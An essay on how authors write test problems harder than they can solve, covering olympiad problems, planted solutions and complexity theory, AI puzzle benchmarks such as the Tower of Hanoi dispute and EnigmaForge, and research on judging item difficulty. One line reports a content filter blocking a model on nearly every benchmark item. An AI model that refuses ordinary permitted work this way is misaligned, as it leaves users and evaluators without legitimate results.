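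The contest's records support the part about the students. According to the IMO, 268 students from 49 countries took part. The country totals in Myers's *International Mathematical Olympiad 1988 (Canberra, Australia) Country Scores, Alphabetical Order* add up to 170 points on Problem 6, an average of 0.63 out of 7 per student. These totals allow at most 12 students to have earned all seven points, so Engel's figure of eleven is plausible. In a report reproduced in the IMO Register (1988), the British team leader called the problem "extremely difficult" and said that a Bulgarian student won the only special prize for his solution to it. Terence Tao, later one of the world's leading mathematicians, won a gold medal that year with one point on Problem 6, according to the IMO team results. West Germany had proposed the problem, but its six students earned a total of two points on it.

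There seems to be no independent confirmation that the selectors failed. Even if they did, the story doesn't show that the students were better at this problem than the experts. The eleven students who solved it were the best of 268, a success rate of 4.1%. If each of the ten experts had the same chance, all ten would fail about 66% of the time. Even if the experts were several times as likely as the students to succeed, it would not be surprising for all ten to fail.

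Mathematicians used Vieta jumping in 1879, and it appeared again in a 1953 paper, so some retellings exaggerate how original the solution to Problem 6 had to be. Hu (2026), for example, writes in *The Infamous Question 6* that it essentially required the invention of a new technique. The technique was new to the olympiad in 1988, so the students hadn't practised it. It is now a standard topic in olympiad training, and Wu was a high-school student when he wrote his explanation. The same problem must be much easier for today's contestants.

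West Germany, not the selectors, proposed the problem, presumably with a solution. If Engel's account is right, a committee can put a question on a test that none of its members can solve, as long as someone else supplies the answer.

### Many drafts and many authors

An author can write many questions and keep only the hardest. Suppose the difficulties of an author's drafts follow a bell curve centred on the author's own ability, with a standard deviation of one logit. On average, the hardest of 10 drafts will be about 1.5 logits above the author's ability, and a test taker as able as the author would have an 18% chance of solving it. Writing ten times as many drafts adds only about one logit. The hardest of 100 will be about 2.5 logits above the author's ability, and the same test taker would have an 8% chance of solving it.

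These figures also assume that the author can tell which draft is hardest. If the author's judgement has a correlation of only 0.5 with true difficulty, the expected gain from 10 drafts falls by half, to less than 0.8 logits. Trying the drafts on real test takers gives better information, but a draft with a mistake in its answer key can look like the hardest.

Pooling authors has a larger effect. Suppose 50 specialists write two items each, for a test of 100. Each can solve their own two items and 10% of the other 98. An author's expected score is then

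$$2 + 0.10 \times 98 = 11.8,$$

or about 12 out of 100. With 500 authors and 1,000 items, the expected score would be 10.2%. The larger pool barely changes the result, because even with 50 authors most of the test was already other people's work.

The difficulty of the pooled test depends on why an author solves only 10% of the others' items. The items may require insights that few people would have even within the right field, or they may be fairly ordinary questions in fields the author has never studied. If each author's closest colleague could solve 80% of that author's items, a test taker who matched those colleagues in every field would score 80% on the test, while the authors score 12%.

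No one person knows that many fields, so pooling questions from many contributors works well against people. It works less well against AI models, which learn from text in nearly every field. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved most of the questions from the Leipzig workshop. This does not show that the model was better than each contributor in the contributor's own field, because the contributors would have scored low on the whole test mainly for lack of breadth.

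### Starting from what the author knows

Authors rarely invent a problem from nothing. They often take a known problem and change one of its conditions, a method the educators Stephen Brown and Marion Walter taught as "what if not". For example, an author could replace ab + 1 with ab − 1 in the olympiad problem. The pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 9) satisfy the new condition, and each gives a quotient of 5. The quotient is always 5, and Vieta jumping proves this too. The new problem has a surprising answer, but anyone who knows the solution to the original can solve it quickly. An author who varies familiar problems will often produce items like this, which look new but need only a standard method.

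Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked 19 AI models to write 30 hard problems each. The weaker models used textbook templates that tested only whether the solver could carry out a known procedure. The stronger models wrote problems whose structure the solver had to discover before calculating anything. About 39% of the valid problems were solved by every model other than the author, so those problems did not separate the models. Human experts may well write fewer routine problems than these models did, but the result shows that asking for a hard problem often isn't enough to get one.

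A mathematician who wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions from experts in many fields, ran into the same limit. He describes in *Humanity's last exam* (cesaregardito) how he began in autumn 2024 with group theory questions that a good undergraduate could answer. The organisers' interface tried each question on up to five AI models and accepted it only if all of them failed. The models solved his undergraduate questions, so he went back to his master's notes and wrote harder ones. The weaker models failed most of these, but OpenAI's o1 solved them at the first attempt.

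He finally had some success with modular representation theory, the subject of his PhD. He doesn't think these questions were necessarily harder. He writes that some topics in his master's course were definitely harder but also more common, and that the models did better on hard but popular topics than on obscure ones. None of his questions on Galois theory, a standard part of advanced algebra, succeeded. He suspects that the models' training data included plenty of Galois theory and very little of his specialty.

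His account fits what happened to Fior, but he kept no record of his failed questions, so it can't establish how much of the effect came from obscurity. An author who relies on rare knowledge has an advantage only until the taker learns what the author knows, and a newer model's training data may include a theorem that was missing from an older model's. The author can look for something more obscure, but the test will increasingly measure what the takers have read.

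### Are closed-ended questions easier than they look?

Questions that must have one definite, unguessable answer can't test much of what experts find hard, such as choosing a good research question or deciding whether an unusual approximation is acceptable in physics. One argument is that this requirement usually makes closed-ended questions easier than they look, even when experts write them.

According to the argument, contributors tend to submit questions they have at hand, because a really difficult one takes much longer to write. Reviewers don't have time to work through every solution, so they judge difficulty partly by vocabulary and overrate questions full of technical terms. Partly open research problems are hard to turn into closed-ended questions, so the test covers the easier parts of research.

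The evidence on what contributors submit is mixed. Cesaregardito searched his old notes and textbooks, but the model-failure filter rejected most of what he found. He reports prizes of $5,000 for great questions and $500 for good ones, so a contributor who cared only about expected earnings would find it worth spending up to ten times as much effort on a great question as on a good one. A more cautious contributor, unsure which questions the judges would consider great, might prefer to write several good ones.

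The claim about technical vocabulary has better support. Xu and colleagues compare two problems by the same AI author. One was a topology problem that required advanced mathematical tools, and 17 of 19 models solved it. The other, stated in two sentences, asked for the number of ways to colour the corners of a regular 12-sided figure under certain rules, and only 11 of 19 solved it. The topology problem is mostly routine once a solver recognises the right theorem, but nothing in the colouring problem suggests how to count. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate their point, so it shows that jargon can mislead a reviewer but not how often it does.

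Stable matchings illustrate the difficulty with partly open problems. Suppose n men and n women each rank the members of the other group. A way of pairing them off is *stable* if no man and woman would both prefer each other to their partners. Nobody knows the largest number of stable matchings that a set of rankings can allow. Mathematicians have constructed cases with about 2.28ⁿ of them and have proved that there can't be more than about 3.55ⁿ. An examiner can't ask for the maximum, because there is no answer key. Asking for the best possible construction has the same problem, since a better one than those known may exist. The examiner could ask for a construction that reaches 2.28ⁿ, but this would give the solver a target that the original researchers didn't have.

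Even a solved problem can become much easier when an author turns it into a closed-ended question. Suppose an examiner wants to use Problem 6 but can grade only numbers, and so asks how many whole numbers up to 10,000 can equal (a² + b²)/(ab + 1) for positive integers a and b. The answer is 100, because the possible values are exactly the squares. A solver with a computer can try small values of a and b, see 1, 4, 9 and 16, guess that the pattern continues, and answer 100 without proving anything. About 4% of the olympiad contestants found the proof, but far more could have spotted the pattern.

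An author can try to choose questions where the obvious guess is wrong. If you mark points on a circle and join every pair with a straight line, the largest number of regions you can make is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. For six points it is 31, so a solver who keeps doubling gets the wrong answer. Such questions are hard to write on demand. Cesaregardito noticed that models sometimes reached the right integer through reasoning that made no sense, and he tried to write questions where the natural guess would be wrong. He succeeded once, and that question became one of his two in the benchmark.

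The argument is therefore convincing about many of the questions people write, but it doesn't show that closed-ended questions have to be easy. Fior's question about the tree had a single answer, and almost no one in 1534 could have derived it by a general rule. To make a closed-ended question hard, its author needs to include a step that the taker can't look up or skip by guessing.

An examiner can avoid the guessing problem by asking for a proof, as the olympiad did. The examiner then needs graders who can tell a correct proof from a flawed one, even if they couldn't find a proof themselves. Someone who would never have thought of Vieta jumping can still check each step of a student's solution.

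## Problems built backwards from the answer or generated by rule

A question writer can multiply 1009 by 2003 on paper in under a minute and get 2,021,027. A solver who sees only the product has to search for the two factors. The obvious method, dividing by each prime number in turn, takes 169 divisions because 1009 is the 169th prime.

The gap between multiplying primes and factoring the result grows quickly with the size of the numbers. A computer can multiply two 100-digit primes instantly, but recovering them by trying every prime would take more than 10^96 divisions. Faster methods exist, but in 2020 a team using the best of them still needed about 2,700 years of processor time to factor a 250-digit number. The person writing the problem doesn't need to be good at factoring, because they start with the primes and only have to multiply them.

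Calculus teachers can use the same trick. Differentiating x·e^(sin x) takes two standard rules and gives (1 + x cos x)·e^(sin x). A student asked to integrate that result must somehow think of x·e^(sin x).

In both cases the author plants a solution. Private knowledge stops helping an author once the test taker learns it, but a planted solution can remain hard to find even when the taker knows exactly how the author made the problem. For example, a taker who knows that the author made 2,021,027 by multiplying two primes still has to find them.

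### A planted solution in a logic puzzle

Planting also works for *satisfiability*, or SAT, the problem of finding values for a set of true-or-false variables that make every statement in a list true. Suppose an author wants a puzzle about which of three guests came to a party. She first picks the answer, that Ann and Cora came and Ben did not. Then she writes statements true of this answer, and after each one she counts how many of the eight possible guest lists still fit.

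| Statement added | Guest lists that still fit |
|---|---|
| (none) | 8 |
| Ann or Ben came, or both | 6 |
| If Ann came, so did Cora | 4 |
| Ben and Cora did not both come | 2 |
| Ann or Cora came, or both | 1 |

She stops when only the planted answer is left. For a party of 300 guests, she could make her list by tossing a coin for each guest, then have a computer generate random statements and discard any that are false for that list. Each check takes an instant, but a solver who tried every possible guest list would face about 2 × 10^90. She might not be able to prove that only her list fits, but that doesn't matter if the grader accepts any list that makes all the statements true.

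Adding guests does not by itself make the puzzle hard. Each statement in the table mentions only two guests, and a computer can solve such puzzles quickly at any size by following chains of implications (if Ann came, then Cora came, so Ben did not). When each statement mentions three guests, no known method is fast on every puzzle.

### Professor Grouse and the young Gauss

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Theorists call a method *efficient* if its time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the problems that an efficient method can solve, and NP contains those for which an efficient method can check a proposed solution. SAT is in NP, and an efficient method for SAT would give one for every other problem in NP. The most famous open question in the field is whether P equals NP.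 Quanta Magazine's *The Researcher Who Explores Computation by Conjuring New Worlds* (2024) describes this as the question of whether many problems that seem hard are easy with the right algorithm.

Impagliazzo (1995) turned this question into a story in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*. As a schoolboy, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss is said to have embarrassed his teacher by summing the numbers from 1 to 100 almost at once. In Impagliazzo's continuation, the teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with finding problems that Gauss can't solve. Grouse must be able to show the class an answer afterwards, so he needs problems whose solutions are short and easy to check, which means problems in NP. His success depends on which of five possible worlds he lives in.

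| World | What holds there | Can Grouse produce problems that defeat Gauss? | Can he know the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | No | Yes, but so can Gauss |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but finding them is itself hard | Only by spending longer than Gauss | Yes, with the extra time |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to produce, but not together with their solutions | Yes | No |
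| Minicrypt | Hard problems are easy to produce together with their solutions | Yes | Yes |
| Cryptomania | Strangers can also agree on a secret in public | Yes | Yes, and he can share them |

In Algorithmica, Gauss can turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding one. In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss could not solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss could not solve in a month. In Pessiland, Grouse can easily find problems that Gauss can't solve, but he can't solve them either. Cryptomania is the most humiliating world for Gauss, because Grouse and a favourite pupil can agree on a problem and its answer by talking aloud in class, and Gauss can't solve it even though he hears everything they say.

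For a test author, the important boundary runs between Pessiland and Minicrypt. It depends on *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020), in *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles*, give the standard definition. Choose a string x of n random bits and compute f(x) with an efficient method. The function f is one-way if every efficient algorithm A, including those that use randomness, satisfies

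$$\Pr\big[f(A(f(x)))=f(x)\big]\le\mu(n),$$

where μ(n) eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and every other fixed power of 1/n. In words, someone who sees only f(x) has almost no chance of finding any input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate. A single multiplication does not meet the definition exactly if the inputs are arbitrary numbers, since many of those have small factors, but cryptographers can build a one-way function from it if factoring is as hard as they believe.

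It is possible to produce hard problems with known answers if and only if one-way functions exist. Given a one-way function, Grouse can pick x, announce f(x), and ask for an input that produces it, already knowing one answer. Conversely, if Grouse has an efficient random procedure that produces hard problems together with their answers, then the function that takes his random bits and returns the problem must be one-way. If Gauss could reverse it, he could recover suitable random bits, rerun the procedure, and read off an answer, so the problems would not be hard.

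Pass and Venkitasubramaniam also proved that in Pessiland, Grouse can produce problems that certainly have solutions, even though he can't find them. For example, suppose an author writes down any 100 numbers of 28 digits each. There are about 1.27 × 10^30 ways to choose some of them, but every total is below 10^30, so at least two different choices must have the same total. The author knows such a pair exists without having found one, and a grader can check a proposed pair by comparing the two totals. How hard it is to find a pair depends on the numbers, and a computer may well be able to do it in a case this small.

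Impagliazzo thought the real world was closest to Cryptomania, because RSA, a widely used encryption system based on factoring, was secure as far as anyone knew. But he warned that there is no theoretical reason for factoring to be hard. People believe it is hard because they have looked for a fast method for decades without finding one. He noted that methods had improved greatly over the same period, and that a quantum computer could factor efficiently. In 1977 the inventors of RSA had published a 129-digit number as a challenge, expecting it to take an astronomically long time to factor. Volunteers factored it in 1994, the year before Impagliazzo's essay.

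### Finding the mistakes of a particular solver

Impagliazzo's worlds concern problems that defeat every efficient solver, but a test author may need to defeat only one, and theorists can prove more about that case. In *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007) showed that if P ≠ NP, then for every efficient algorithm that tries to solve SAT, an efficient procedure can generate puzzles that the algorithm often gets wrong. The procedure takes a description of the algorithm and produces at most three puzzles, at least one of which the algorithm gets wrong.

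The proof uses the algorithm to search for its own mistakes. Suppose the algorithm answers yes when asked whether a guest-list puzzle has a solution. Grouse then asks whether there is a solution in which Ann came, and whether there is one in which she stayed away. If the algorithm answers no both times, its three answers contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. If it answers yes to one of the questions, Grouse fixes Ann's attendance to match and moves on to Ben. Eventually he gets either a contradiction or a complete guest list that he can check.

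Next, Grouse writes down the claim "there is a solvable puzzle of size n for which this procedure fails to find a solution". Anyone could check a proposed example efficiently, so Grouse can translate the claim itself into a SAT puzzle, which he gives to the algorithm. For a size at which the procedure does fail, the claim is true, and one of three things happens:

- The algorithm says that the translated puzzle has no solution. It is wrong, and Grouse has found a mistake.
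- The algorithm says that there is a solution but contradicts itself while filling it in. One of the three puzzles in the contradiction is a mistake.
- The algorithm finds a solution, which describes a smaller puzzle on which the procedure fails. Grouse then runs the procedure on that puzzle and gets either a wrong "no" or a contradiction.

Grouse may not know which of the three puzzles the algorithm got wrong, so he still lacks an answer key. Bogdanov, Talwar and Wan (2009) solved this problem in *Hard instances for satisfiability and quasi-one-way functions*. Their procedure produces a puzzle that the algorithm calls unsolvable, along with a solution, though it needs a slightly stronger assumption when the algorithm uses randomness. They also gave a generator that works against every algorithm with a given time limit, provided the generator can run longer than that limit, and they say Grouse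 may well be willing to spend more time on a problem than Gauss is. This is why the table lists Grouse as able to know the answers in Heuristica.

Vereshchagin's *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* raised the error rate that the generated puzzles can force on a randomised algorithm from nearly one in six to nearly one in three. The algorithm would still be right about two-thirds of the time.

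### Why these theorems don't settle a particular test

Researchers have proved the links between these ideas, including that one-way functions exist if and only if hard problems can be generated with known answers. They have also proved that if P ≠ NP, an efficient algorithm's mistakes are easy to find. But P ≠ NP is a conjecture, and so is the stronger claim that one-way functions exist. Almost all specialists believe that P ≠ NP, and most cryptography relies on the existence of one-way functions.

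Even proofs of both would not show that a given set of questions is hard. The definitions describe behavior as n grows without limit, while a test has a fixed number of questions of fixed size. A program that stores the answers to a 100-question test solves it instantly, and no theorem in this area rules out such a program.

Growth rates can also be misleading at practical sizes. A method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is inefficient by the theorists' definition, but it needs only about one step at n = 100. A method that takes n^100 steps counts as efficient, even though it needs more than 10^30 steps at n = 2. The theorem about an algorithm's mistakes guarantees that they occur at infinitely many sizes, but those sizes might all be too large for any test.

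If one-way functions exist, an author can in principle set problems that a more able solver can't solve, and still know the answers. Impagliazzo assumes that Gauss, as a genius, is faster than Grouse by any fixed power of n, yet in Minicrypt Grouse can still set problems that Gauss can't solve.

### Traces of the planted answer

If one-way functions exist, some way of planting a solution is safe, but the one a particular author chooses may not be. Suppose someone sets a factoring problem by multiplying the neighbouring primes 1009 and 1013 to get 1,022,117. The solver takes the square root of the product, rounds it up to 1011, squares that to get 1,022,121, and subtracts the product. The difference is 4, or 2², so the factors are 1011 − 2 and 1011 + 2. This shortcut works just as easily on two neighbouring 100-digit primes.

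The random guest-list puzzle has a less obvious flaw, which is that its claims are true more often than false. Suppose each statement says that at least one of three claims is true, and each claim says that a certain guest came or stayed away. For any three guests there are eight such statements. The author starts with a guest list, discards the statement whose three claims are all false for that list, and picks at random from the other seven. Across those seven, the claim about each guest is true four times and false three times. If the puzzle mentions a guest 100 times, about 57 of those claims will be true and 43 false. A solver who ignores the logic and goes with the majority will be right about that guest more than 90% of the time.

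The author can remove this clue by also discarding the statement in which all three claims are true. Each claim is then true in exactly half of the remaining six statements. But the reversed guest list, which swaps those who came with those who stayed away, now fits too. Other clues may remain, and the author can only look for those that someone has thought of. A solver who finds one will get high scores for a reason unrelated to skill at logic puzzles.

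### Making items harder by rule

Psychologists were generating test items by rule long before anyone tested AI models. The simplest case is *digit span*, in which an examiner reads out random digits, usually one per second, and the test taker repeats them. Most adults can repeat about seven. An examiner with an ordinary memory can write a list of 15 digits in a few seconds, and the list is also the answer key. The examiner can make the item harder by adding a digit.

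Practice can change what such a test measures. In a study at Carnegie Mellon University published in 1980, a student went from recalling seven digits to about 80 after about 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and learned to remember groups of digits as running times. When the researchers switched to letters, he could recall about six. The longer lists of digits had come to measure his skill with this method rather than how much he could hold in mind.

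Matrix puzzles are a more complex example. The test taker sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing and works out which figure completes the pattern. One rule might add a side to the shape at each step, while another makes each shading appear once in every row. The psychologists Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell reported in 1990 that people made more errors on puzzles with more rules, partly, they argued, because people had to keep track of several rules at once. In 1998, Susan Embretson used a similar analysis to design new puzzles, choosing in advance the rules and how much solvers would have to keep in mind. In both studies, such features accounted for more than half of the differences in difficulty among the puzzles.

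An author can therefore aim for a difficulty before anyone has tried the item, but only roughly. Suppose the difficulties in a set of puzzles have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and the rules explain 60% of the variance. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √0.4, or about 0.95 logits, so a puzzle aimed at 4 logits would land between 3 and 5 about 70% of the time. Predictions are least reliable for the hardest puzzles, because they extrapolate from easier puzzles to ones that hardly anyone has solved.

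### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

AI researchers often use a puzzle called the *Tower of Hanoi*, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses a short recursive program of this kind to generate puzzles and their optimal solutions.

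In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. These models produce a long chain of working before they answer. The researchers ran each model 25 times on each puzzle and checked every move with a simulator. Accuracy fell to near zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that size, the models also began to produce less working, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt hardly helped.

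In another of the puzzles, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models did worst on this puzzle, but it has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the models had scored zero on these unsolvable cases. The revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* leaves them out, explaining that larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle's structure. Shojaee and colleagues defend their main finding by arguing that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, even though the puzzle with three pairs takes only 11 moves to solve.

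Building each puzzle from a known solution, or running a solver on it first, would have prevented the mistake. A generator that only increases a number can start producing unsolvable puzzles without any visible sign, and the scores look the same as if the puzzles were very hard.

Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, also argues that the Tower of Hanoi results measured how much a model would write out. He asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, instead of a full list of its 32,767 moves, and nearly all the answers were correct, although he ran only a few trials. By his own estimate, however, the models had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, so a length limit can't explain failures at eight. He suggests they stopped before they ran out of room. Shojaee and colleagues reply that on the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong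 move typically came around move 40, long before any limit.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, the model began to fail at about eight disks. On river crossings that had solutions, it reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat that held four. The hardest solvable cases were four and five pairs with a boat that held three.

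The 100-pair puzzle has a longer solution than the one with five pairs and three seats, but the solution is much easier to find because a boat for four can carry two complete pairs. One pair stays with the boat and ferries the others across one pair at a time, so no actor is ever without their own agent. This takes 197 crossings, all repeating the same step. With five pairs and three seats, the solver has to split pairs up, and most ways of doing so break a rule.

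A longer puzzle can still make a solver fail, even if no move is harder, because each move is another chance to make a mistake. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time, and the ten-disk puzzle about once in 30,000 attempts. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. It tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with the disks' labels shuffled, and the fall in accuracy fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate.

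A constant error rate doesn't fit everything Shojaee and colleagues saw. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. They also report that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model that always picks the most likely word can still make mistakes.

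Later work has moved towards studying how systems carry out long procedures. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and chooses each move by a vote among repeated answers. It completed the 20-disk puzzle, which has 1,048,575 moves, without an error. To have a 50% chance of that, a system must make fewer than one uncorrected error in about 1.5 million moves. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the optimal strategy in the prompt, so it tests whether they can follow instructions for a long time. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine families of puzzles and includes GPT-5 Pro, which is newer than any model in the Apple study.

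Adding more disks in response to the million-move result would not stop a system that can write and run the short recursive program. Such a system can solve the puzzle at any size, limited only by the time it takes to print the moves. The whole series depends on one method, as Fior's thirty cubic equations did. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools for running programs because they wanted to study the models' own reasoning. That is a reasonable aim, but their scores are little evidence of what the same models could do with a computer.

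### EnigmaForge

*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) combines planting with generation by rule. The benchmark, published in September 2026, gives a model invented documents, such as receipts, letters and logbook notes, with a logic puzzle hidden in them. One version of each item doesn't state the question, so the model has to work out what the documents require, solve the puzzle, and take the action that a rule in the documents prescribes.

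The generator starts by choosing the facts, for example whose name was on a crate, and derives clues from them until only those facts fit. To confirm this, it adds the statement "the chosen answer is false" to the clues and uses a SAT solver to show that they can't all be true. A second program checks the result by trying every possibility. The generator then removes the clues one at a time and confirms that each removal makes another answer possible, so every clue is necessary. The four statements about Ann, Ben and Cora would pass both checks. The puzzles have from 8 to 42 unknowns.

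Eisner ran 25 models on 600 items. GPT-6 Astra did best, recovering every fact and choosing the right action on 80% of the items. When items had no stated question, success rates ranged from about 4% to 80%, so the benchmark was far from saturated.

Some of the low scores were unrelated to difficulty. The provider's content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of the 600 items, and the model did well on the 14 it answered. Eisner rightly treats such scores as lower bounds. He also reports that GPT-6 Sol's success rate with the question hidden was 95% to 98% at every difficulty level but 75% overall, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

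The logic was easy. A simple program that was given the formal clues and applied them one by one scored 0.998 out of 1 for recovering the facts, higher than any model. The models' difficulties must have come mostly from reading the documents and from the all-or-nothing scoring of the final action. An author who wanted to test deduction would need a different kind of puzzle, and adding more unknowns to this one might not help.

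The proof of uniqueness covers the formal clues, but the models mostly had to work from English. In Eisner's worked example, one document reads "Nothing in the record states the consignment tag carried Juno's mark", and adds that the absence is itself the record. In the answer key, this counts as a clue that the tag did carry Juno's mark. Most readers would take it to leave the matter open. Without this clue, the puzzle has more than one solution. The generator checks that a program can extract the formal clues from the text, but Eisner has no results from human readers, so nobody knows how many people would reach the planted answer.

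## How well people judge the difficulty of questions

A puzzle generator can aim for a rough level of difficulty by adding rules, but the author of an ordinary exam question has to guess how hard it is, often before anyone has tried it. The organisers of a national exam risk a leak if they try out their questions on students, and the writer of a very hard test may not find enough people who can solve any of it.

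An author who misjudges a question's difficulty can lose most of the information it would have provided. A question that is three logits too easy gives less than a fifth of the information it would have given at the right level. An author with ten drafts also has to guess which one is hardest.

### Judging a question when you know the answer

Knowing the answer can make a question look easier than it is, an effect psychologists call the *curse of knowledge*. In 1990, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to name about half of the songs. The listeners named 3 out of 120. On the Rasch scale, the tappers underestimated the difficulty by about 3.7 logits.

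Kelley and Jacoby (1996) asked people how difficult anagrams would be for others, either after solving each one themselves or with the solution in front of them. Koriat and Bjork (2005) report that people predicted the difficulty quite well after solving an anagram, but much less accurately when they could see the solution.

Someone who needs forty seconds to unscramble *pnaoi* learns something about how hard it is, while someone who sees it printed next to *piano* has to rely on a theory of what makes anagrams hard, which may be wrong. For example, *nopia* has the same solution and looks easier because it is easier to pronounce, but Topolinski, Bakhtiari and Erle (2016) found that pronounceable anagrams are harder to solve. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers suspect that people put less effort into an anagram that looks easy.

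Seeing the answer to a question sometimes helps people judge its difficulty. In an experiment at Indiana University, 128 students estimated how likely their classmates were to know the answers to 80 trivia questions. Some students had to answer each question first, some saw the correct answer, some did both, and some did neither. Their estimates were more accurate if they answered first, and also if they saw the correct answer.

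Answering a question before estimating its difficulty can mislead people when the question has a popular wrong answer. In a later experiment, one question was which restaurant chain had the most branches. Many people said McDonald's, but the correct answer at the time was Subway. When people answered such questions without learning the correct answer, their estimates had no detectable relation to the real difficulty.

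These results probably differ because trivia questions and anagrams are hard for different reasons. A trivia question is hard if few people know the answer, and people who see the answer can tell how obscure it is. An anagram is hard if finding the solution takes a long search, but it's hard to tell how long the search would take after seeing the solution. Difficult reasoning questions are more like anagrams. For example, someone who starts from the sequence 0, 2, 8, 30 and builds an olympiad problem around it never has to search for the sequence.

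People who build a question around a solution they already have never solve it themselves, so they can't judge its difficulty better by trying harder to imagine the test taker's position. They can ask a colleague to solve the question without seeing the solution and then estimate its difficulty. This works only if the colleague can solve it, so it is least useful for the hardest questions.

### Studies of people who write and review tests

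Researchers usually compare judges' estimates of difficulty with how students later did on the questions, and report a correlation. The correlation is 1 if the estimates follow the real difficulties perfectly, and 0 if the estimates and the real difficulties are unrelated.

The most direct evidence comes from authors who judge their own questions. Kibble and Johnson (2011), in *Are faculty predictions or item taxonomies useful*, asked eight physiology lecturers to label their exam questions easy, moderate or hard before students took them. The labels were right 48% of the time, compared with about a third for labels picked at random. The correlation between intended difficulty and students' scores was −0.19. A negative correlation is expected, since students should score lower on harder questions, but this one is very weak.

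The exams still ranked students reliably. A class contains students of many abilities, so an exam whose questions happen to vary in difficulty can measure most of them. An author who wants to measure only the best test takers can't rely on this accidental variation.

Professional test developers have also struggled to judge difficulty. Bejar (1981), in *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics*, worked with four developers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS) with 3 to 20 years of experience. They estimated the difficulty of multiple-choice questions about written English, discussed their reasons, and then saw the results from about 2,000 students. After three sessions of three hours each, their combined estimates still correlated below 0.50 with the real difficulties.

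Bejar then gave the developers four more sessions, each on particular kinds of grammatical error, and told them the average difficulty of each kind. In a final test on 100 questions, their estimates still fell well short of the 0.80 correlation he thought necessary for replacing trials on students, which is roughly the correlation between the difficulties of the same questions on two occasions. The developers found the exercise useful but frustrating, and never worked out why some questions about the same error were harder than others.

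Test writers did better in Enright and Bejar's (1989) *An Analysis of Test Writers' Expertise*, where they predicted the difficulty of verbal analogies well. Güler, İlhan and Taşdelen Teker (2021), in *A Comparison of Difficulty Indices Predicted by Experts and Calculated Empirically*, found large differences among ten experts in educational measurement, including the test's own authors. *The impact of repeated item development training* (2024) followed 62 members of a medical faculty through two workshops. In a case study by Sydorenko (2011), summarised in Sayın and Bulut's (2024) *The difference between estimated and perceived item difficulty*, item writers' predictions were only weakly related to how well 35 students of Russian did.

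| Study | Judges | Items | Agreement with real difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bejar | 4 test developers | Written English; 100 in the final test | Below 0.50 in early training; well short of 0.80 at the end |
| Enright and Bejar | Professional test writers | Verbal analogies from a graduate admission test | "Quite good" |
| Sydorenko, as summarised by Sayın and Bulut | Item writers | Questions on Russian conversations | Weak but statistically significant |
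| Kibble and Johnson | 8 lecturers | About 300 physiology questions | −0.19 with students' scores |
| Güler and colleagues | 10 measurement experts | 25 questions on educational measurement | 0.25 to 0.71 individually; 0.61 combined |
| *The impact of repeated item development training* | 62 medical faculty members | 316 exam questions after the second workshop | 0.14 over all questions |

These correlations determine how much an author gains by picking the hardest-looking of ten drafts. In the earlier example, an author with perfect judgement gained about 1.5 logits. With a correlation of 0.71, like that of the best Turkish expert, the author would gain about 1.1 logits. With a correlation of 0.19, the gain would be only 0.3 logits, which is hardly better than picking a draft at random.

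### Why the results differ

How well people judge difficulty depends partly on the type of question. Enright and Bejar found that an analogy is harder if its words are difficult or if the relationship between them is, and a test writer can see both on the page. In a grammar question, the same error may be obvious in one sentence and hard to spot in another. *Predicting item difficulty of science national curriculum tests*, an analysis of 216 questions for 11-year-olds in England, notes that attempts to predict difficulty from a question's features rarely explain more than 25% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Researchers have done better with matrix puzzles, where a few rules determine most of what the solver has to do.

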